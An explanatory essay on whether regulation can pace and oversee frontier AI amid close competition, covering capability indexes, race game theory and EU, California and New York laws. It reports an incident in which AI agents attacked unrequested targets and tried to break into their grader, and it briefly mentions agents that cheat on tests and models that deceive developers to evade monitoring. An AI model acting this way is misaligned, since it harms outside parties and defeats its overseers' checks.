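# Can regulation slow and oversee frontier AI development when a few developers compete closely?

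## The frontier developers, how close they are, and the calls to slow down

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In late 2026, three American companies fit that description on almost any public measure: Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (whose DeepMind laboratory makes Gemini). Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and several Chinese companies are some way behind. According to Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, the best Chinese models have trailed the American ones by seven months on average since 2023.

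During 2026, scientists and executives at these companies began publicly asking for some way to slow down. They gave the same reason for not slowing down alone, which was that the other companies would pass them. Whether rules can help depends on two questions that people often treat as one. The first is whether a law, a voluntary commitment or an agreement can change how fast the most capable models improve. Deliberately limiting that rate, without necessarily stopping, is called pacing. The second question, about oversight, is whether people outside the companies can find out what happens inside them and get problems corrected.

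Regulation could oversee AI development without slowing it, or the reverse. A government could put inspectors in every laboratory and leave the pace of development unchanged. It could also limit the number of chips a company may use for training and still learn little about whether the resulting models are safe. But a slowdown would depend on some oversight, since no company is likely to slow down just because a rival promises to do the same.

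### How developers make a frontier model

A model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, which takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips, the model predicts the next fragment of text across a huge body of writing and code, and the training program repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Pretraining gives the model a lot of knowledge but leaves it poor at carrying out tasks, so reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of the training for good conduct also happens after pretraining. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model of that name to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (the effort to make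 a model pursue what people intend).

The company's own staff then use the model, often before any customer does, which is called internal deployment. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how AI speeds up the company's research, charts "internal access" to Claude Mythos Preview separately from the model's later availability. Release comes last, usually as a paid service. Some developers instead publish the parameters for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". A rule that applies only at release does not cover the earlier stages, including internal deployment, when a model can already help build its successor.

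### How close the companies are

One developer's lead over another is the time the trailing one would need to reach the leader's present capability. Estimating this lead requires a common scale, and the most useful public one is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). The index combines results on many benchmarks (standard tests with scored answers) into a single number. A statistical model uses overlapping results to estimate how hard each benchmark is, so that performance on the harder ones carries more information. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. These values are arbitrary, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

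Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). At that rate, one point corresponds to about 26 days of progress. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, an independent evaluation group. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts.

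GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, by Epoch AI's count. Based on this record, we can call two developers close when the lead is under three months, and a leader clearly ahead when the lead is over six. Those thresholds correspond to about 3.5 and 7 index points. If the old rule of thumb about time horizons still holds, a leader three months ahead can handle tasks about 1.6 times as long as its rival can, and a leader six months ahead about 2.6 times as long.

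These cutoffs are conventions, with an ambiguous range between them, and the lower one is close to the smallest difference the index can reliably detect. The 90% interval for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ran from 159.3 to 165.8, about three points either way, so a measured gap of a month or two might not be real.

On 1 September 2026 the five American companies' best scores stood as follows, with the gaps converted at 14 points a year:

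| Developer | Best model | ECI | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 4.6 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.4 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.3 |

Anthropic and OpenAI were effectively level, Google and xAI were in the grey zone, and Meta was just past it. That order lasted less than two months. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put Google's new Gemini 4 Argon at 166, tied with Claude Fable 5.1, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place. On 11 November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. On the trend line fitted in September, the frontier would have been at about 168 by then, so Fable 5.2 arrived about five months early.

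Arriving earlier than a trend predicts is different from leading a rival by five months, though. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, names it and Fable 5.2 as the top models on the index. Comparisons across months are also rough, because Epoch AI refits every score as new results come in, and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes a change in the statistical method.

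A second scale is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. It gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Artificial Analysis (2026) bases 60% of the current version on private test sets or held-out answers, which makes it harder for developers to train for the test. In late October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and Gemini 4 Argon with 50. Three weeks later the order had changed again. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 first, GPT-6.2 Astra second at about 62, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. Google had moved from eight points behind the leader to about two behind OpenAI.

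Which developer leads also depends on the task. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 in mathematics, scoring 170 on a mathematics-only version of the ECI, but trailed it in software engineering, 164 to 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, ahead of Fable 5.2, on 206 professional tasks in fields from chip design to law.

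The gaps nearly vanish when ordinary users vote between two anonymous answers. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), ratings from such votes in March put Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 22 points of each other on a chess-style scale. A 22-point gap means voters would prefer the top company's answer to the fourth company's about 53 times in 100. The ECI had xAI more than five months behind the leader in the same month, so the votes probably miss differences that show only on hard problems. Comparing two of the newest models, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz similarly finds in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Fable 5.2 is no better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes but is worth using when a task is difficult, complex or long. AI research consists largely of such tasks.

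On this evidence, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were close in November 2026, with Anthropic ahead on the two broad indexes. But all of these figures cover only models that outsiders can test. A company using a much stronger model internally could be clearly ahead without anyone outside knowing.

### Why speed became a policy question

For most of the field's history, people did the work of building AI, and progress went about as fast as people and chips allowed. That has changed with recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, which can then speed up the next round. *When AI builds itself* applies the term only to a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Anthropic wrote in mid-2026 that "we are not there yet" by that definition, although Claude already wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. A few months later, Dario Amodei,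 Anthropic's chief executive, used the term more loosely and wrote that the process was starting across the industry.

Under either definition, the policy problem is that checking AI systems does not speed up along with building them. At Anthropic, human review became the bottleneck when Claude began producing code faster than people could review it. The same problem affects safety testing, legislation and public debate on a larger scale. If new model generations arrive sooner but a proper check takes just as long, a developer must either check less or wait. Small faults in how today's models behave could also compound as models build their successors, and become harder for people to understand.

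Anthropic itself lists ways the trend could stall, including a shortage of chips or electricity, or a lasting inability of models to judge which research problems are worth pursuing. It thinks a stall is unlikely, but it sells AI and so has reasons to believe in its product. The public scores partly support its view. Progress on the ECI sped up from 6 points a year to 14 when reasoning models arrived. Amodei dates a further, drastic acceleration to about the summer of 2026, but the scores show that one less clearly. The leading models of July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, scored about two points below the existing trend, and scores jumped above it only in the autumn. Perhaps Amodei was judging from models that outsiders could not yet test.

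The second reason for the calls to slow down was an accident. In 2026 a swarm of AI agents (models that take actions on computers by themselves) caused the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, named after the developer and a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. They also sacrificed individual agents for the success of the group and tried to break into the grader that scored their work. The incident harmed nobody and did minimal economic damage.

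Amodei fears that a more capable swarm that behaves equally badly could, within 6 to 12 months, take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's forecast, and others could reasonably disagree about the date or the damage. His underlying observation is better supported, that similar but milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic. The presence of a grader suggests that the agents were being trained or tested. If so, a rule about releasing models to the public would not have covered them.

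### The calls to slow down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading laboratories did. The letter came just after GPT-4's release, at the start of the year in which it led other models. That was the only recent period when one developer was clearly ahead.

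Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. He argues that the models of that year could not act coherently as agents and had little ability to deceive, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of later ones. This argument is persuasive for alignment research but less so for coordination. Anthropic points out that arms-control regimes took decades to build infrastructure and trust. Similar work on AI could have started in 2023 whatever the models were like.

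*When AI builds itself* also sets out what a real slowdown would need. Several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Someone would have to settle what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a laboratory that cheats may take the lead. A single company could pause tomorrow, but that would mostly change which company leads.

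*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by AI employees released on 28 July, starts from the same difficulty. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatures on the day of its release (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the text. None of the first twenty signatories listed works for xAI.

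The statement calls for the option to slow down, not an immediate slowdown, so people with quite different views of the danger could sign it. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" in which no actor is willing to stop unilaterally.

Amodei's essay of September 2026 went further and said that the companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Progress would still seem fast, he wrote, and training would not halt. Developers would take the time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. An extra year or two before models reach critical capability could, in his view, greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly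 in order:

- Each frontier developer gives a team of independent evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can verify safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
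- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and as far as anyone can verify compliance.

A company can take only the first step on its own. That step affects oversight but does not by itself slow development. Limits on speed start with the second step, which requires rivals and governments to agree.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already backed the ability to slow down, according to a comment that Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher, attached to the July statement. The White House chose voluntary commitments, signing an accord with the companies in September. At the end of November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier model by six weeks, to January. It also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models may help improve future ones. Linford (2026) reports in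 *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* that OpenAI and Britain's prime minister followed.

At the recent rate of progress, models gain about 1.6 points on the ECI in six weeks, less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. In ninety days they gain about 3.5 points, enough to erase a close lead. A company that waited ninety days alone could easily drop from first place to second, which is presumably why Anthropic took the six-week delay by itself but proposed the ninety-day one to Congress.

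## Why close rivals cut safety, and what a common rule changes

If only one company waits ninety days, it bears all the disadvantages of waiting, while its rivals share the benefit of the lower risk. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can help predict when companies will race and what would stop them.

### A race between two companies

Suppose two equally capable companies compete for a market worth 100. Each can pace, taking the time to make its models safe, or race. If both make the same choice, they split the market. If only one races, it gets 80 and leaves 20 for the other. Each company that races also adds an independent 20% chance of a catastrophe that destroys the market for both. A company that races alone therefore expects 80% of 80, or 64. If both race, the market survives with a probability of 64%, and each expects 32. These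 numbers are invented, and the table gives A's payoff first:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 50, 50 | 16, 64 |
| **A races** | 64, 16 | 32, 32 |

If B paces, A gets 64 by racing and 50 by pacing. If B races, A gets 32 by racing and 16 by pacing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same goes for B. Both race and get 32 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither company is reckless or wrong about the danger, because each leaves its rival's losses out of its calculation.

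Racing gains A 14 if B paces and 16 if B races, so any expected penalty above 16 makes pacing the better reply in both cases. With an expected penalty of 15, A would pace if it expected B to pace, but race if it expected B to race. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the fine has to exceed 32. It also has to apply to both companies, because a fine on A alone would leave A with 16 and B with 64. A binding rule that removes the option of racing gives both companies 50, so both have a selfish reason to want one.

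Greater danger changes the companies' incentives. If each racer adds a 40% chance of catastrophe, a company's payoff is 48 if it races alone, 12 if it paces alone and 18 if both race. Each company would now rather pace if it is sure the other will too. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. Penalties therefore matter less than before, while proof that the rival is pacing matters more.

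In the table, the switch happens when each racer's risk passes 37.5%, but the table counts a catastrophe only as the loss of the market. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay published on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, counts a catastrophe as a loss in its own right. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the switch happens at a risk of 10%.

Some executives talk as if they were in a stag hunt. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Dario Amodei agreed, but added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. These statements don't commit the companies to anything, and the companies may disagree about how large the danger is. If A believes the risk is 20% and B believes it is 40%,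 A will race whatever B does, and B, knowing that, will race too.

### How much safety a small lead buys

Real companies choose among many levels of safety, not just two. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of that choice. Each team has a capability c and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the first transformative AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

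Now suppose all teams know each other's capability, and the top team leads the second by a gap D. The top team chooses safety s. If the second team accepts defeat, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). If it instead cuts its safety to just below s − D, it gets the higher score and its expected payoff is about s − D. Overtaking is better for the second team when s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. So D/e is the highest safety the top team can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it.

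With an enmity (e) of 0.8 and a gap of 0.05, the top team can maintain a safety level of at most 0.0625 without giving the second team reason to overtake it, and the probability of disaster is almost 94%. With a gap of 0.2, it can maintain 0.25, which still leaves a 75% chance of disaster. If the leader with the smaller gap tried a safety level of 0.5, the second team would expect a payoff of 0.1 from accepting defeat and almost 0.45 from overtaking. The leader would then have to cut its safety level until it reached 0.0625, where both options give the second team an expected payoff of 0.0125. This matches the paper's formula, in which a team can maintain complete safety once its gap is at least as large as e.

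These percentages are not forecasts. The gap has no unit that converts into months or into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the model simply assumes that safety costs capability one for one. The useful part is the proportion: if the gap halves, so does the safety that the leader can afford. (Whether an actual leader would spend its lead on safety is a different matter.)

The paper also has formulas for different numbers of teams and for what the teams know. With an enmity of 0.8 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, they give these chances of disaster:

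| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| 3 | 17% | 42% | 46% |
| 5 | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, partly because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability strongly affects who wins. In that case, adding teams makes a very capable winner more likely, and very capable teams take fewer risks.

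Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, found that the case against publishing capability scores depends on the higher score always winning. Under that assumption, a company that learns it has a close rival cuts its precautions, while one that knows nothing about its rivals has less reason to. If luck also plays a part, public knowledge is often safer, because companies that discover they are far apart compete less.

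Emery and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. This made the race in their model more dangerous, because the teams that are behind cut safety the most and every team can rely on the others' precautions. The change seems right to me for the present race, because several companies had incidents with misbehaving agents in 2026. A rule that covered only the leader would miss some of the danger.

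Whether a closer race is riskier depends on how much the rivals mind losing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that keep learning about a technology and can deploy it now or wait until they understand it better. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard waits, and the risk rises if it catches up. But a bitter rival that is only somewhat behind will gamble on an unsafe version, so the risk falls if it catches up.

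### More companies and more compute

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above the human level. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of "doom" but delays AGI. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, a larger part of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

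They also find a critical number of firms above which the expected value of reaching AGI turns negative for each firm, but the firms race anyway. A firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe that another firm caused, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why executives warn about a technology while spending billions of dollars on it, although sincere disagreement about the risk would explain it too.

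The critical number also determines whether restricting compute makes AI safer. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical number. With few firms, extra resources can leave more room for safety, so restricting compute could increase the risk. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) uses a different model and finds that the effect of cheaper compute on safety depends on whether performance or safety improves faster as compute grows. A government cannot determine from either model which case applies to it. A limit on chips is therefore hard to justify on safety grounds without evidence of what companies would do with the chips they have left.

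Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation into fewer, larger developers does better. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A government-backed project that puts safety before speed could also help, both by offering a safer route to AGI and by encouraging private firms to be more careful. These benefits hold only in some environments. The model is about the race to AGI, so it does not show whether the public would accept the other effects of a few companies controlling the technology.

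### What changes when a rule binds everyone

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how a common rule would change a race between AI developers. In its model, three laboratories develop AI from the point where it automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses the share of its compute that goes to capability research. The starting figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, in which companies at full speed need 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. A rule that sets the same research share for every laboratory, at the level that is best for them jointly, lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the risk to 6%.

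The gap is this large mainly because a month's delay lowers a racing laboratory's chance of taking the prize from a rival. Gan measures danger as a hazard added up over the whole period, which comes to about 1.39 at full speed. A racing laboratory accepts one more month only if this lowers the total by about 0.083. Of that reduction, 0.0025 is due to ordinary impatience, 0.005 to each laboratory counting only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and 0.075 to the chance of taking the prize. Under a common rule, all the laboratories arrive later together, so nobody's chance of the prize changes and each accepts a month's delay for a reduction of just 0.0025.

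One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one laboratory slows to the common-rule pace by itself, the other two reduce capability research from 50% of their compute to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful because they expect rivals to slow down when a firm makes a convincing commitment to safety. Gan's laboratories do slow down a little in this example, but smaller acts of restraint can make rivals speed up if the prize is small compared with what every surviving company keeps.

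Requiring more safety work without limiting speed has a similar weakness. When Gan raises the share of compute spent on safety from 5% to 25% at every laboratory, the racing laboratories increase their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. With the same safety work and a common rule on speed, it falls to 4%. Stafford and colleagues found a similar offset, in which a safer technology can lead a competitor to deploy a more powerful version than it otherwise would.

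I would trust the direction of Gan's results more than their size. Gan adjusted how much the chance of winning the prize depends on arriving early to make the laboratories race at the assumed speed, so the model cannot prove that competition makes real companies race. If the starting risk of catastrophe is 25%, a common rule still lowers it to about 4%, but the prize then explains less than half of the difference on average. The 69 months are not a policy proposal. They require cutting capability research to 0.06% of compute, and the calculation leaves out revenue from customers and the public benefits of better AI. A milder rule that delays the finish by at most 12 months still leaves a 47% risk.

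### Whether rivals can hold back without a rule

Companies can watch each other and respond, which a one-off payoff table leaves out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms, with no government involved, that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Danger arises once the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. When danger is low, racing is stable but lasting restraint is not. In a middle range, either can be stable. When danger is high, racing is no longer stable, and a leader will pause until safety knowledge or its rival catches up.

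But this depends on whether the firms can see each other's capabilities. If a model's capabilities stay hidden until deployment, a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes it more tempting to abandon restraint. Outside inspection of internal models could then slow development indirectly, by giving each firm a reason to trust the others.

Firms may keep racing even when they can see each other's actions. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that cannot restart once they stop, then add uncertainty about whether a rival is rational or would never stop. If trust is low enough, the firms race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can make matters worse at first, because each firm would rather wait for the other to stop first.

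*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which paired participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, raising that maximum from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. In exploratory analyses of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. This fits the idea that people's restraint depends on seeing their rivals show restraint. However, the participants were individuals playing for themselves, and a setback affected only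 the player who took the risk, so the experiment does not test how companies treat a danger they share.

### How well the assumptions hold

In most of these models, the winner takes a large prize. The AI market has not worked like that so far. In the autumn of 2026, the lead in the public rankings changed hands within weeks. But some advantages of being first could last. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) lists user data that improves the next model, customers' switching costs, and the use of a better internal model to build its successor faster. The third would matter most if recursive self-improvement takes hold.

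RAND, a research organisation, contrasts the view that rivals catch up by imitating the leader with the view that AGI could make a lead permanent. Nobody can tell from the record which view is right, but companies may race if they merely think a permanent lead is possible. How much the prize depends on arriving early has a large effect on incentives. When Gan halves that dependence, the risk falls from 75% to 49%.

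First-mover advantages also do not always make firms rush. Choi and colleagues found that a firm may hold back so that a rival's release reveals whether the technology is safe. Firms can even release later than would be best for them jointly. This seems more relevant to products whose faults customers would discover than to a model that causes harm inside the laboratory.

Safety work often slows developers down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a company that delays a release for more testing and loses market share to a less cautious rival. But some safety work also improves the product. A coding agent that cheats on its tests is less useful, so the company has a commercial reason to fix it. Safety and speed conflict most over precautions that customers never notice, such as checking a model before staff use it internally or waiting to train its successor.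 The market rewards those precautions least, so a law can add the most there.

Finally, there may be more than one prize, or the winner may share it. OpenAI and Anthropic have led in different kinds of work, so a company that loses one contest can still earn money elsewhere. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model of Armstrong and colleagues to a windfall clause, a promise to share extreme profits from AI. Sharing makes losing less bad, which lowers enmity. With the small gap of 0.05, reducing enmity from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the safety level the leader can maintain from 0.0625 to 0.25, the same increase it would get from a lead four times as large.

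### The race to the top

Companies also compete for staff and customers who care about safety, which Amodei (2026) calls the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. He reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is real, but considers the opposite pressure very strong.

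In the payoff table, a good reputation works like a penalty for racing. Pacing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does only if that reputation is worth more than 16 to the company. Amodei gives no figures to show whether it is worth that much, and he runs the company that benefits from the story. The mechanism is still plausible, because more than a thousand AI employees signed the July statement on pacing and companies compete hard for such people. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is little evidence on how well these work in the long run.

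This pressure is more likely to spread practices that outsiders can see, such as publishing risk reports or admitting evaluators, than to slow anyone down. A rival can copy a published safety method without losing its place, but would risk falling behind if it copied a six-month delay. Amodei says that the race to the top works best for the leading company, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. He now also wants legislation with speed limits.

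## What existing laws require, and whether they affect speed

None of the main laws on frontier AI limits the pace of development. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 are in force, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has also enacted a law. These laws mostly require developers to plan for severe risks, disclose those plans and report serious incidents. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the think tank AEI defends mandatory transparency as a starting point, arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

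The table compares the three laws that matter most here. FLOP are the arithmetic operations that computers carry out while training a model.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | Over 10^25 FLOP, or a Commission decision | Over 10^26 FLOP; most duties need revenue over $500 million | Close to California's |
| At release | Risks assessed and reduced; under the Code, a report to the regulator | Public transparency report | Published safety framework and transparency report |
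| Serious incidents | Report without undue delay | Report in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report in 72 hours |
| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | State Attorney General | State Attorney General, alongside a new oversight office |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
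| Power to halt training | None stated | None | None |
| Power to halt internal use | Doubtful | None | None |
| Power to halt release | Yes, within the EU | None | None |

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those whose capabilities match the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The Commission can decide that a model belongs in this class, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP does. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects this threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumes" suggests, because it is the only clear cutoff.

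The provider of such a model must test it, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Systemic risks include loss of control, cyberattacks, and help with chemical or biological weapons. The Act leaves open how much testing is enough, and a Code of Practice fills in the details. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties bind companies either way. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed. Meta did not, and can expect more requests for information as a result.

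One commitment in the Code could slow development. Signatories promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. This applies before release as well as after, so a company that took it seriously might have to stop a training run. But each company defines acceptable risk for itself and is the first to judge whether its model meets that definition. A company with a rival one month behind has a strong reason to be lenient in both.

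The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It would normally start by demanding documents. If those are not enough, it can have independent experts evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk or, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding.

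A set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, came into force a few days before these powers did. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in hiring, to December 2027, or to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. The CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) says the AI Office's role has expanded to include sole supervision of products that a company builds on its own model. For example, the same office can examine both a GPT model and ChatGPT.

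Enforcement will probably start slowly. Christoph's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's duties taking effect, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. A fine against a frontier developer before August 2027 would be fast by comparison. The team that handled the early cases had years of experience in competition law and more staff than the AI Office's small unit for the most advanced models. Christoph cites a recommendation to expand supervision of general-purpose models to at least 160 people by 2030.

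Even the power to withdraw a model covers only the European market, so a company could obey the order and continue to train the model's successor in the United States. The Act also exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and its preamble suggests that a model used purely for internal work may fall outside the rules. The threat of losing European customers could still make a company more careful at every stage, but this effect would be indirect, and a company that uses a new model mainly to build the next one has less to lose.

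### California's SB 53

California's law covers far fewer companies and gives the state weaker powers, but it deals with internal use more directly. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

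A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and how it reviews those measures before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. According to a California Assembly analysis, the law requires companies to explain whether and how they manage the risk but sets no particular standards for doing so.

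The company must then comply with its own framework. If the framework says, for example, that the company will stop training if a model can design a biological weapon, SB 53 makes that promise a legal duty, and breaking it can lead to a penalty. But the company can also change the framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A promise to slow down would therefore bind the company only until it changed the framework. Having to publish the change makes backing out embarrassing, which may deter companies somewhat while they compete for staff who care about safety.

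The timing rules do little to slow a release. A developer has to publish its transparency report "before, or concurrently with" making a new model available, so it can do both at the same time. For internal use, a large developer has to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. At the present rate of progress, a model may already have helped to build its successor by the time the summary arrives.

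These summaries are also confidential, which protects trade secrets and may encourage frankness but limits how much they can help slow a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies restrain themselves more easily when they can see each other's internal capabilities. California's officials may learn from them that one company is holding back, but its rivals will not.

### The incident that SB 53 missed

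The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident was an early test of the reporting rules. AI agents broke out of their task and attacked outside targets, but California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

The reason is probably in the definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four situations. The first two are theft of or tampering with a model's parameters, and loss of control of a model, either of which counts only if it results in death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents' attempt to break into the grader is closest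 to this fourth situation, but the law also requires deception and the higher risk.

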